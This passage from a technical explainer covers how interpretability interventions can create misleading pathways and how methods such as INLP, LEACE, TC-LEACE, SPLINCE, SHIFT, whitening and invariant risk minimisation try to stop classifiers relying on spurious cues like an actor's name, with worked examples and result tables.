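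Suppose DAS uses the direction halfway between topic and sentiment, θ = (0.71, 0.71). The two reviews differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along θ is (1, 1). Adding it to the meal review gives (0, 0.5), which has a positive score. The swap has turned a difference in topic into a change in sentiment, which makes it look as if the topic controls the sentiment.

Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", followed by a prompt for the overall sentiment. The noun always related to food or entertainment, and the adjectives were either both positive or both negative. They searched for an intervention at layer 22, on the full stop after the adjectives, that would make entertainment count as positive and food as negative. Their version of DAS was slightly more flexible than usual because it could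 detect a difference along one direction and make the change along another.

After training on 600 pairs of sentences, they tested the intervention on pairs with new nouns and adjectives. Transferring the supposed feature between a food sentence and an entertainment sentence raised the probability of the target label relative to the other label 37-fold on average. For example, if the source sentence was about breakfast, the intervention made "negative" more likely for a sentence describing a concert as "impressive and rewarding". This success on new words shows only that Llama represents the two topics consistently and that some direction changes its answer, although such a result would normally be reassuring.

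### Telling a used pathway from a created one

The simplest control is to change the text instead of the representation. If the topic controlled sentiment, replacing "breakfast" with "concert" should move the prediction the same way the intervention does, but in the two-entry example it has no effect. The actor circuit analysis does start from an effect of changing the text, because changing the name in the review changes GPT-2's answer.

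Another control is to remove the feature and see whether the model's ordinary accuracy drops. Sutter and colleagues did this for two-digit addition in Llama, where their method had found a two-dimensional feature that seemed to carry the one from the units to the tens. Removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model could evidently add without it. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. By contrast, the DAS direction that Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment passes this test, because erasing it sharply lowered accuracy.

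When removal has no effect, other components may have compensated, or the edit may have been too weak. The edit was too weak when Khan and colleagues erased a probe direction for the names in Laya. It changed the difference between the competing answers' scores by 0.11 on average, less than the 0.20 for a random direction, so they drew no conclusion from it.

It also helps to run the same search for a relation that makes no sense, because if that search succeeds too, finding the plausible relation provides little evidence for it. When a model adds two numbers, for example, carrying should change the answer by 10, but Sutter and colleagues could use the same feature to change it by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy.

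Last, they moved representations to many points in the fitted plane and recorded the output at each. For ordinary grammar in the language model Pythia, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produced plural verbs. For a made-up rule that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, masculine and feminine subjects were separate from each other, but both lay outside the regions where the output changed, so the intervention had to move them to places that a change in gender alone would not. They reported this check for grammar and addition, and the removal test only for addition. They reported neither for sentiment, so the claim that Llama doesn't normally use the topic there rests on the design of the sentences, in which the adjectives determine the answer.

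A circuit of whole heads needs to be compared with circuits for other tasks as well as with random heads, because some components are important for almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, none of them sentiment, in five language models. Removing a task's own circuit generally did more damage than removing a random set of the same size, but removing a different task's circuit did about as much damage as removing its own. The difference between those two was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with another.

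The actor circuit does better on this point because switching off its heads greatly reduced the effect of the names but left ordinary classification almost intact.

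## Removing a cue by projecting it out of the representation

In concept removal, a developer edits the representation just before it reaches the linear head, rather than tracing the cue's path through the network. If the representation contains no information about whether a review names Spielberg, the head can't use his name. But it is hard to remove the name without also removing sentiment.

### Iterative null-space projection

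The obvious edit is to train a probe for the cue and project out its weight vector. That probe then gives every text the same score, but a new probe can often still find the cue, because networks tend to encode a property along many directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the projection. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), has four steps:

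1. Train a linear probe to predict the cue from the representations.
2. Project the probe's weight vector out of every representation.
3. Train a new probe on the result and project again, until no probe does better than guessing the more common value.
4. Retrain the classifier's head on the projected representations.

One test of INLP used 100,000 tweets, labelled happy or sad by their emojis. The cue was whether the author wrote in African American English or Standard American English. Half the tweets were happy and half were in African American English, but the share of African American English tweets that were happy varied. The gap in the table is the difference between the two dialects in how often the classifier correctly labelled tweets of the same sentiment.

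| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | Gap before | Gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 19 points | 16 points |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 29 points | 22 points |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 38 points | 24 points |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 45 points | 15 points |

The original classifier's accuracy rises with the imbalance, presumably because the test tweets were imbalanced too and using the dialect helped. Removing dialect can therefore lower accuracy without removing any sentiment information. But a classifier that ignored dialect would probably score about 76% in every row, and accuracy after INLP was only 67% in the last row, so INLP had removed some sentiment information as well.

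On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, 300 rounds of INLP lowered the accuracy of a BERT-based occupation classifier from 80.9% to 75.2%. They also nearly halved the typical gap between its accuracy on men and on women in the same occupation, from 0.184 to 0.095.

INLP protects only against linear probes. After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network was still 85.0% accurate.

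Many of INLP's rounds may also be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out one direction, the difference between the average representations with and without the cue. This was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at preventing linear probes from detecting the cue, and it changed the rest of the space less.

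### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest edit that hides a cue from all linear probes. Their formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average representation. W is a matrix that rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions (W⁺ undoes this), and P is the projection onto the directions in which the rescaled data correlates with the cue. For a cue that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

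r(h) = h − [q·(h − μ) / (q·δ)] δ

The vector δ is the average representation of texts with the cue minus the average for texts without it, and q = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance of all the representations. The vector q points in the same direction as the linear discriminant for the cue. LEACE uses q to measure how strongly a text shows the cue, then subtracts that amount along δ. INLP uses the probe's weights both to measure the cue and to set the direction of the subtraction.

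After this edit, texts with and without the cue have the same average representation. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the cue can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. Equal averages imply linear guardedness because a linear predictor's average output for a group is its output at the group's average representation, which is now the same for both groups. With a convex loss, replacing each output with this shared average cannot increase the expected loss, so a constant prediction does at least as well.

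The guarantee has several limits:

- It does not cover nonlinear classifiers, including any layers that come after the edit.
- It holds exactly only for the texts used to fit the edit. A probe may do slightly better than a constant on new texts, especially if the fitting sample is small compared with the number of dimensions.
- It concerns all texts together. Among positive reviews alone, a linear probe may still be able to tell which ones name Spielberg.
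- It does not mean that the classifier's prediction stays the same when the name changes.

LEACE lowered occupation accuracy on BERT representations of the biographies only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and narrowed the typical gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the head on the edited representations, the gap widened to 0.158, while accuracy rose only to 78.1%. The edited representations evidently still contained gender-related information that a new head could use.

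Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer to keep later layers from using a cue. They fitted each layer's edit after applying the edits to earlier layers, since each edit changes what the next layer receives. They tested this on parts of speech rather than on a narrow cue such as a name.

### How projection can create reliance on a cue

The two-coordinate model from earlier, in which sentiment and Spielberg's name agree in 90% of reviews (ρ = 0.8), shows how these edits can go wrong. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate, sentiment, ignores the name. But a probe for the name points along (0.59, 1), because positive sentiment is also evidence that a review names Spielberg. Here is what each edit does to the average review of each kind:

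| Review | Before | After projecting out the probe | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, names Spielberg | (1, 1) | (0.31, −0.18) | (0.14, −0.08) |
| Positive, does not name him | (1, −1) | (1.18, −0.69) | (1.22, −0.72) |
| Negative, names Spielberg | (−1, 1) | (−1.18, 0.69) | (−1.22, 0.72) |
| Negative, does not name him | (−1, −1) | (−0.31, 0.18) | (−0.14, 0.08) |

The first coordinate now depends on the name. Naming Spielberg lowers a positive review's score from 1.18 to 0.31 after the projection, and from 1.22 to 0.14 after LEACE. The classifier was originally right on 84% of reviews, whether or not the cue agreed with the label. After the projection, it is right on 64% of reviews where the cue agrees with the label and 91% where it disagrees. After LEACE, the figures are 56% and 92%. On data like the training set, where the cue agrees with the label in most reviews, overall accuracy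 falls to 67% after the projection and 60% after LEACE.

LEACE's guarantee holds here. Among reviews that name Spielberg, 90% are positive and average 0.14 on the first coordinate, while 10% are negative and average −1.22. The overall average is therefore zero, as it is for the other reviews. To reach that average, LEACE had to lower the first coordinate of every review that names him, because most of those reviews are positive.

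INLP would project again, since a linear probe can still detect the name with about 58% accuracy after the first projection. In two dimensions, a second projection leaves nothing.

### The lemma of Kumar, Tan and Sharma

In this model the probe benefits from using sentiment because the name's own coordinate is noisy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use sentiment even if the cue's coordinates alone identify the cue perfectly. Their lemma concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest texts. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if a linear boundary can separate the data and training continues long enough.

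In an example with four texts, each text has coordinates (sentiment, cue). Two texts name Spielberg, (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two do not, (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The cue coordinate alone separates the two pairs, and the nearest texts are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe along (0.71, 0.71), which weights sentiment and the cue equally, also separates them and increases this distance to 1.41. A max-margin probe therefore lies along this mixed direction, even though the cue coordinate alone is just as accurate.

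The lemma requires only that sentiment can separate the texts closest to the original boundary by their cue value, as it does for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Sentiment and the cue don't have to be correlated overall, and in this example they are not.

Kumar and colleagues then prove that if INLP's probe for the cue gives weight to both sentiment and the cue, the first projection mixes the two, and later projections can't undo this. If the probe gives weight only to sentiment, the projection damages sentiment and leaves the cue untouched. With enough rounds, INLP can destroy everything in the representation. The proof assumes that the representation has separate coordinates for sentiment and the cue, which should make removal easier.

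They tested the prediction without these assumptions on 10,000 tweets. The task was to classify sentiment, and the cue was the author's race, inferred partly from dialect. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on tweets from only one of the two groups, so the classifier could not use race to predict sentiment. An ideal removal method would not change this classifier. They then froze it and ran about 20 rounds of INLP, fitting the probes on datasets that differed in κ, the share of tweets in which sentiment and the cue agreed. At κ = 0.5 the two are uncorrelated, and κ = 0.9 corresponds to ρ = 0.8 in the model.

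Accuracy fell below 60% for every value of κ except 0.5. Retraining the head after each round reduced the damage, but accuracy still dropped by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8.

Stopping the projections early may not keep the classifier from relying on the cue. In a synthetic task, the label depended on whether a text contained number words, and the cue was the text's length. With κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about seven projections, which would be a natural place to stop. By then, changing a text's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not relied on length.

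These results also complicate a common test for whether a classifier uses a cue, which is to remove the cue and see if accuracy drops. Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the cue, and removing it still lowered their accuracy.

### The spuriousness score

On real tweets, the researchers could not simply edit the cue, so they propose a score based on the texts in which cue and label disagree:

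ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f / Acc*|

Acc_f is the classifier's accuracy on these texts, and Acc* is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the cue. Acc* is estimated by training a classifier on texts that all have the same cue value. If Acc_f is 64% and Acc* is 84%, the score is 0.24.

With the absolute value, the score can register reliance in the wrong direction, as happens after projection, but it doesn't treat the two directions equally. In the two-coordinate model, a classifier with weights (1, 0.59) scores 0.24, while one with weights (1, −0.59) scores only 0.09. The second relies on the name just as much, but its reliance raises accuracy on the texts that the score counts, and accuracy has less room to rise than to fall. Reporting accuracy separately for texts where cue and label agree would show the problem.

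### Adversarial removal

Another approach is to train the network itself to hide the cue. An adversary, which is a probe trained alongside the classifier, tries to predict the cue from the representation. The network adjusts the representation to minimise

L_sentiment − λL_cue

where L_sentiment is the classifier's loss, L_cue is the adversary's loss, and λ sets how much hiding the cue matters. The adversary meanwhile minimises L_cue. In practice, a "gradient reversal" step flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the network.

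Ravfogel and colleagues say adversarial methods are notoriously hard to train. They cite earlier work in which a new classifier with the same design as the adversary could often recover a cue that adversarial training seemed to have removed.

Kumar and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that the adversary may fail to detect the classifier's use of the cue. Suppose the network passes on only one number, and the adversary predicts the cue from its sign. There are four texts, again written as (sentiment, cue): (1, 1), (3, −1), (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). If the number is the sentiment coordinate alone, the adversary is correct on two of the four, and the closest texts are at a distance of 1 from the sentiment boundary. If the number also includes some of the cue, along (0.89, 0.45), no sign changes, so the adversary is still correct on two. But the closest texts are now at a distance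 of 1.34, so a max-margin classifier selects the mixture. Under further assumptions about the texts near the boundary, the mixture also scores better on the combined objective, and training will move away from a solution that uses only sentiment even if it starts there.

The adversary's accuracy is also hard to interpret when sentiment and dialect are correlated. If they agree in 80% of tweets, the adversary can predict dialect with 80% accuracy from a representation that contains only sentiment. An accuracy of 80% therefore does not show that the dialect information has been removed, and reducing it to 50% would require discarding sentiment.

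Adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score on MNLI, but not to near zero. On tweet sentiment it made no significant difference compared with ordinary training. It also caused an MNLI classifier that had ignored negation words to start using them.

### Fitting the cue direction where sentiment does not vary

In the two-coordinate model, balancing the cue across the labels removes the cue component from the sentiment direction and the sentiment component from the cue probe, so projecting the probe out leaves the sentiment coordinate intact. This agrees with the tweet experiment, in which κ = 0.5 was the exception. Balancing doesn't guarantee this result in general, since the four texts that illustrate the lemma are balanced and the max-margin probe still depends on sentiment.

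If there is too little data to balance, researchers can fit the probe on only positive or only negative reviews. The probe then can't use sentiment to predict the name, except through differences in how positive or negative the reviews are. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend this as a refinement of INLP, with each round's probe fitted to examples with one randomly chosen label. But they used it in their tweet experiment, and INLP still lowered accuracy to 67%, so it does not solve the problem on its own.

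He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why the choice between all reviews and reviews of one label matters. Let β be the share of positive reviews among those that name Spielberg minus the share among the rest, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the model. Suppose a sentiment score averages d higher for positive reviews than for negative ones and does not otherwise respond to the name. Reviews that name Spielberg then score βd higher on average because more of them are positive. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so if the separation stays the same in both groups, the edit must lower the score of Spielberg reviews by βd relative to the others. Therefore, when sentiment and the cue are correlated, any edit that hides the cue from linear probes across all texts must either remove the linear sentiment signal or leave the cue readable among texts with the same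 label.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the average representations equal within each label. It uses one formula for all texts, so new reviews don't need labels. In the two-coordinate model, it turns both (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 0.4), which removes the name's effect and leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

He and colleagues tested this only on images. In one test, the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so β was 0.77. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, and the tube remained about as detectable within each diagnosis as it was after LEACE. Fitting TC-LEACE requires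 examples of all four combinations of label and cue, so it can't be used if every Spielberg review in the training data is positive.

After TC-LEACE, a probe can still use sentiment to predict that a positive review probably names Spielberg. This is acceptable when the aim is to make a sentiment classifier ignore the name, but not when it is to hide the name. The two versions of LEACE correspond roughly to the two independence conditions that Veitch and colleagues derived. LEACE makes average linear scores independent of the cue across all texts, while TC-LEACE does so within each label, which is the condition for reviews in which the writer's opinion caused the text.

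### Preserving sentiment's covariance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep LEACE's guarantee but add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE (which they first called SPLICE), looks for the smallest linear edit M that satisfies

M Cov(h, cue) = 0 and M Cov(h, sentiment) = Cov(h, sentiment)

The first condition prevents linear probes from detecting the cue. The second preserves the covariance between the representation and sentiment, so the average difference between positive and negative texts stays the same. Both conditions can hold as long as the representation's covariance with the cue and its covariance with sentiment point in different directions.

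SPLINCE was tested on identifying professors' biographies, with gender as the cue, and on detecting toxic comments, with language as the cue. After each edit, the head was retrained with a penalty on large weights. As the correlation between task and cue grew stronger, SPLINCE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE.

SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE depends on whether and how the developer retrains the head. Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if the head is retrained without a penalty. SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same directions and differ only in where they place the remaining information, a difference that an unpenalised head can compensate for. The choice between them matters if the head stays fixed or a penalty limits its weights.

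Language models normally generate text with a fixed head. Holstege and colleagues tried to stop Llama models from choosing "he" or "she" by occupational stereotype ("plumber") while preserving factual gender ("waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a word's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. This multiplier fell to 0.85 with LEACE and 0.79 with SPLINCE, where 1 would mean no effect. The multiplier for factual gender fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and 13.4 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore retained more of the factual signal than LEACE, but it still changed that signal's effect on the output.

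SPLINCE is also subject to the conflict that He and colleagues describe. In the two-coordinate model, it moves the average positive review that names Spielberg to (0.56, 0.44) and the average one that doesn't to (5, 4). The average over all positive reviews is still 1 on the first coordinate, but only because the few without the name now have extreme values. Real representations have more dimensions, so the distortion should usually be smaller. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort representations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

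### Changing the cue's value instead of erasing it

Erasing a cue can leave a representation unlike that of any ordinary text. A developer can instead move the representation to where it would be if the cue had its other value, producing what researchers call a counterfactual representation. In the two-coordinate model, a positive review that names Spielberg should move from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The developer can then check whether the prediction changes, as in a cue swap but without editing the text, or train the head on both representations.

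The direction of the move matters as much as it does for erasure. The average difference between reviews with and without the name is (1.6, 2). Subtracting this from (1, 1) gives (−0.6, −1), which looks like a negative review, so the move changes the sentiment as well as the name. Among positive reviews alone, the difference is (0, 2), and subtracting it gives (1, −1), which removes the name and leaves the sentiment unchanged.

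For a linear head, setting the cue to the same value in every text is almost the same as projecting it out. It changes the representation h to h − (v·h)v + tv, where v is the cue direction and t the chosen value, so the score differs from the one after projection only by the constant t(w·v), where w is the head's weight vector. The difference matters mainly if nonlinear layers follow, because they may respond unpredictably to representations unlike those in training.

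### Switching off interpretable features

All these edits need texts with known cue values, and fitting the direction within each label also needs texts in which the cue and the label disagree. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) proposes SHIFT, a method that needs neither kind of text. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most. A developer finds the features with the largest effect on the classifier, judges which are irrelevant to the task and switches those off. The developer can then retrain the head, but this is optional.

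Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on distinguishing nurses from professors in the biographies, not on sentiment. Gender predicted occupation perfectly in the training data. On test data without this correlation, the original classifier, built on a small Pythia model, was right 63% of the time, compared with 93% for one trained on balanced data. Switching off 55 features that people had chosen raised its accuracy to 88.5%, and retraining the head raised it to 93%. Before retraining, SHIFT did as well as switching off the 55 features that mattered most for predicting gender on balanced data, which suggests that people had chosen the features well.

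Other researchers have since simplified the procedure. The original experiment used autoencoders at many points in the network, but *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports good results with a single improved autoencoder and a language model judging the features. *SAEBench* (2025) selects the features automatically and uses the debiased classifier's accuracy to compare autoencoders. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier reads the feature values directly after the gender features are set to zero, which avoids converting them back into an ordinary representation.

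Critics argue that the occupation test was too easy. Words such as "she" and "Mr" reveal most of the gender information, so features that merely detect certain words are enough to pass it. They repeated the experiment using only the 10 of the 55 features that came from the embedding layer, where the network has not yet combined information from different words:

| Features switched off | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
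|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 at the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

Removing the 10 word-level features helped the worst group more than removing the other 45 together. The critics then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts and trained an ordinary linear classifier on an early layer, without an autoencoder. It correctly classified 93.7% of the balanced test data and 89.2% of the worst group. On the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, its accuracy was 86.5%.

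The critics conclude only that this test can't show SHIFT is better than deleting words, not that SHIFT fails. An actor's name in a film review would be an equally easy test, while the film's genre would be a harder one. Researchers have tried to separate a review's sentiment from its product category, which is closer to the harder test.

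## Regularisation: penalties and rescaling that discourage use of the cue

Projection edits a representation after the network has learned it. Regularisation changes the training itself, so that the classifier comes to rely less on the cue in the first place. Developers add a penalty to the loss that ordinary training minimises:

total loss = loss on the training data + τ × penalty

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ = 0 gives ordinary training. Researchers designed most of the penalties below to address spurious cues, but the most common one has a different purpose and can increase reliance on a cue.

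### How the usual penalty can favour a cue

The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, ‖w‖². It discourages the large weights that a classifier would need to fit chance patterns in its training data. But it also penalises the use of some features more than others.

Suppose that capital letters move representations a long way, so that the variance is 25 along the cue direction and 1 along the sentiment direction. The standard deviations are then 5 and 1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the head needs a weight of 0.2 on the cue or 1 on sentiment. The L2 penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 for the cue weight and 1² = 1 for the sentiment weight, so the penalty for the same influence on the score is 25 times smaller with the cue.

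Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the L2 penalty's preference for high-variance directions in whitened coordinates, which rescale the data to have variance 1 in every direction. If v is the weight on a whitened coordinate and λ is that direction's variance before whitening, the penalty is the sum of v²/λ over all directions, so the same v is penalised less where λ is larger. Logistic regression without a penalty has the same preference if it is trained by gradient descent and a linear boundary can separate the training texts. It then approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest ‖w‖ of all those that keep every text at least a fixed margin from the boundary.

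Training texts in which the cue misleads may not counteract this preference, because a classifier can memorise them. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples with one genuine feature, one cue on a scale five times larger, and up to about 2,000 noise features. The cue agreed with the label in 90% of examples. With enough noise features, ordinary logistic regression used the cue for most examples and the noise features to fit the exceptions, which did not help on new data.

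Their remedy is to whiten the representations before training the head, so that the L2 penalty penalises every direction equally. Whitening requires no information about the cue. In the simulation, it gave nearly perfect accuracy even in the worst group when there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features, it still did much better than ordinary training.

They also prove what the whitened max-margin classifier converges to as the numbers of examples and noise features grow, with more noise features than examples:

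weight on the genuine feature = (ζ − ρ²) / (ζ² − ρ²)

weight on the cue = ρσ² / [γ(ζ² − ρ²)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the two features, ζ = 1 + σ², ρ is the correlation between cue and label, and γ is the scale of the cue. With σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and γ = 5, the weights are 0.973 for the genuine feature and 0.004 for the cue. Even allowing for its larger scale, the cue moves the score only about 2% as much as the genuine feature does.

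This result depends on the genuine feature having very little noise. In the two-coordinate model of sentiment and Spielberg's name, with σ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and γ = 1, the weights are 0.405 and 0.238. Their ratio is 0.59, the same as for the linear discriminant, which was right on only 64% of reviews where the name pointed to the wrong label. Whitening removes the advantage of a large cue, but any correlated cue still helps the classifier when sentiment is noisy. The theorem also assumes that both features are equally noisy, and a less noisy cue would get more weight however the data were scaled.

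The tests on real data did not include sentiment. In Waterbirds, a set of photographs, the task is to identify the type of bird and the cue is the background. Whitening the representations of a fine-tuned image network raised worst-group accuracy on this task by 13.5 points. On MNLI, the only text benchmark, whitening made no significant difference, although the classifier did rely on directions with smaller variance, as intended. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation, the cue in this test, may not be a high-variance feature, and that the classifier may need negation to perform the task.

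### Staying close to the pretrained model

Whitening leaves the network alone and changes only how the head uses its representations. Chew and colleagues try to prevent fine-tuning from distorting the representations. They reason that a pretrained language model has never seen the sentiment labels, so it cannot have learned that "movie" goes with negative reviews in one particular dataset. They tested four ways of keeping RoBERTa close to its pretrained state:

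- Frozen model: train only the head.
- Constrained outputs: penalise the cosine distance between each token's representation and the one the pretrained model gives it.
- Constrained parameters: penalise Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ is one of the network's internal numbers and θᵢ⁰ is its pretrained value.
- Prompt tuning: freeze the model, but train a set of artificial prompt vectors that it processes along with the text.

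They used the Amazon reviews described earlier, in which every training review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. The last column repeats their measure of how far fine-tuning moved "movie" towards sentiment words:

| Training | Accuracy on reviews that follow the pattern | Accuracy on ordinary reviews with either word | Movement of "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 67.4 |
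| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 0 |
| Constrained outputs | 92.9% | 85.7% | 2.3 |
| Constrained parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 4.8 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% | 0.1 |

Constraining the parameters removes most of the damage caused by the cue, barely lowers ordinary accuracy, and requires no labels for the cue. In toxicity detection, where the cue was the word "people", it raised accuracy on ordinary comments containing that word from 50.3% to 80.9%.

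The table also suggests that the movement of "movie" is not the main cause of the errors and may be only a symptom. If it were the main cause, the methods that moved the word least should have been the most robust. The frozen model did not move it at all and was the least robust of the four, and constraining the parameters worked better than constraining the outputs although it allowed more movement. The frozen model may have done worst because its representations contain a weaker sentiment signal, which makes the head rely more on the cue.

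Freezing the encoder also failed to protect the actor-name classifier that Grunenwald and colleagues trained on DistilBERT. Misleading names still lowered its accuracy by 18.6 points, because the head could use whatever the pretrained representation contained about the names. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods can remove an association the model learned in pretraining. They also measured robustness only for correlations they had created by filtering. For "spielberg" in SST-2, they examined how the word moved but not whether any of the four methods reduced errors.

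### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) identifies unreliable cues by comparing training sets, called environments. Suppose Spielberg's name goes with praise in 90% of the reviews that mention him on one website and 70% on another, while "masterpiece" is equally reliable on both. The difference is a reason to distrust the name. IRM therefore looks for a representation on which the same classifier head is optimal in every environment.

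Solving this problem exactly is intractable, so researchers usually minimise a simpler objective:

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + τ · (dRₑ(s·f)/ds)²], with the derivative taken at s = 1

Rₑ(f) is the average loss of the classifier f in environment e, and s is a number that multiplies all of the classifier's scores. The classifier is underconfident in an environment if a larger s would lower the loss there, and overconfident if a smaller s would. The derivative is zero when neither change would lower the loss.

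Suppose a classifier uses only a cue that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Trained on both together, it learns that the cue is right 80% of the time and gives scores of 1.39 or −1.39. It is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second, with derivatives of −0.14 and 0.14. A second classifier that uses only sentiment, and is right 75% of the time in both environments, has derivatives of zero.

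| Classifier | Loss, summed over environments | Penalty at τ = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Sentiment only | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

Ordinary training selects the classifier that uses the cue, whereas IRM selects the one that uses sentiment. Shrinking the cue classifier's scores towards zero would remove most of its penalty, but its total would still be about 1.38. If the cue were right 80% of the time in both environments, however, the cue classifier's derivatives would also be zero and IRM would select it.

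The penalised actor-name classifier described earlier used IRM with τ = 100. Grunenwald and colleagues used the two halves of its training data as environments. Names matched the label 100% of the time in one half and 85% in the other. With the penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, while accuracy with the original names fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Whether the penalty reduces total errors depends on how often names mislead. If no reviews had helpful names, about 31% would need a misleading one before the penalised classifier made fewer errors overall. Only 5% of reviews in the training data had an inserted name of either kind. A stronger reason to use the penalty is that errors caused by a person's name may matter more than other errors.

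Weaker penalties cost less:

| τ | Accuracy over all versions of the reviews | Drop from Freeman's name in negative reviews | Drop from Sandler's name in positive reviews | ACAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

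ACAC is lowest at τ = 100 only because the effects of the two names partly cancel there. The average absolute effect of a name is about 10 points at τ = 100 but 6 at τ = 75, so the weaker penalty gives both higher accuracy and less reliance on the names. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names have unequal associations in the pretrained representation, so that the same penalty suppresses them at different rates.

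IRM had larger effects on their other tasks, none of which was sentiment classification. They combined each of three tasks (judging whether a book review was helpful, the topic of a news article and the genre of a film) with each of the three mechanisms that can produce a spurious correlation. When they reversed the cue at test time, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. When the cue still worked, IRM was less accurate, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Their results for confounding are inconsistent, because ordinary training beat IRM in every confounded setting in their search for τ, whereas the main results favour IRM. They do not explain the difference.

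### What IRM needs from its environments

These experiments used artificial environments in which the link between cue and label varied while everything else stayed much the same. Performance tended to improve as the variation grew. Natural groupings often don't vary in this way. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on MNLI in which IRM helped little when the environments were different genres of text, but helped more when researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. If Spielberg's films are equally popular on two websites, collecting reviews from both will not expose his name as a cue. Although IRM does not need cue labels, a developer may need to know the cue to create useful environments.

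Differences between sites in the share of positive reviews cause another problem. Suppose that "excellent" appears in 10% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones on both sites. On a site where half the reviews are positive, a review with this word has a 91% chance of being positive. On a site where only 20% are positive, the chance is 71%. The word means the same thing on both sites, but the best prediction from it differs, so IRM may discourage the classifier's use of the word. The nine comparisons avoided this problem by keeping the labels balanced.

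The experiments also trained only a linear head. When all the layers of a large network are trained, it can fit nearly every training text, as the MNLI model did, with at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group. When the loss is close to zero in every environment, its derivative is usually close to zero too, so the penalty disappears even if the network relies on the cue. It is therefore uncertain how well IRM would work in a fully fine-tuned sentiment classifier.

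### Penalising entanglement

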